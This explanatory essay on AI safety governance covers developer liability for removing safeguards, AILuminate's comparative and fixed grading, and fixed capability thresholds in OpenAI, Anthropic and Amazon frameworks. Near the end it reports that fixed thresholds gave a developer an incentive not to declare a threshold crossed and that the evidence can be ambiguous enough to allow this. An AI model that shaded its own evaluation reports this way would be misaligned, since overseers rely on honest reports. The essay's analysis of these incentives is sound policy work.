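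The liability of AI companies can be compared to that of asbestos mine owners. Suppose a worker spends his career at five mines, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the other four mines would still have made him ill. If courts accepted this argument, nobody would be responsible for his death. Courts in some jurisdictions would instead hold every owner liable. An AI company that had introduced a safeguard and later removed it could be in a worse position than the mine owners, since it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

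Anthropic replies that a developer that holds back alone may avoid blame while careless developers take over the market, leaving the public no safer. This is a serious argument, and it may justify staying in the market when others are reckless, but it does not by itself justify everything the clauses allow. To justify removing a particular safeguard, a company would have to show that keeping it would threaten the company's market position and that removing it would add little harm. Williams and colleagues point out that strong safeguards can also attract customers and staff.

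A regulator can't give this reply either, because it can impose the same rule on every mine or developer in its jurisdiction at once. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in its current policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

### Grades that mix both approaches

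A grading scheme can use comparison where models are still poor and a fixed standard where they are good. AILuminate, a safety test that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, works like this. It sends a model thousands of prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and counts the responses that break its rules. Four of the five grades depend on how the model compares with a reference built from openly accessible models of modest size. The top grade has a fixed limit. If the reference breaks the rules on 2% of prompts, the grades work out as follows:

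| Grade | Rule | Rate of bad responses in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

The lower grades are useful to a buyer who wants to know how a product compares with what is freely available. Like other comparisons, they are also unaffected by some errors in the automatic judge. If the judge wrongly doubles the number of responses marked as bad for every model, the ratios don't change, but "excellent" becomes twice as hard to reach.

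If MLCommons replaced the reference with one that broke the rules on only 1% of prompts, a model that broke them on 1.8% would fall from "good" to "fair" without having changed, but an "excellent" model would keep its grade. This makes the top grade the closest to a certificate, though it covers only the hazards and kinds of prompt in the test. By the rule of three, supporting that grade also takes about 3,000 prompts without a single bad response.

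### Fixed capability thresholds

Companies also set thresholds that don't depend on what their rivals have released. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, roughly speaking, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model at this level needs safeguards during development as well as at release.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the version it released more widely refuses advanced cyber requests. Astra would have crossed the threshold even if a competitor had already released an equally capable model. Under the 2025 clause, a competitor's release could have affected only the safeguards OpenAI required.

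Crossing such a threshold showed that Astra was dangerous without safeguards. OpenAI still had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough to make the model safe to release. This second judgement is also absolute, and harder to make because it depends on how attackers will behave.

Fixed thresholds can also discourage honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that one reason Anthropic rewrote its policy was that declaring a threshold crossed would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. The evidence is often ambiguous enough to allow this. When Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A company comparing itself with a rival has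 similar discretion, since it can also choose how to interpret the evidence about the rival.

Some of these thresholds are themselves comparative. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, and one of Anthropic's current thresholds uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline. Because those dates are fixed, new releases don't make it easier for a model to stay below the thresholds. Amazon's framework instead uses existing tools as the baseline. If those include other companies' models, each public release raises the baseline for the next, and a model that would have crossed the threshold in 2025 might not cross it a year later.
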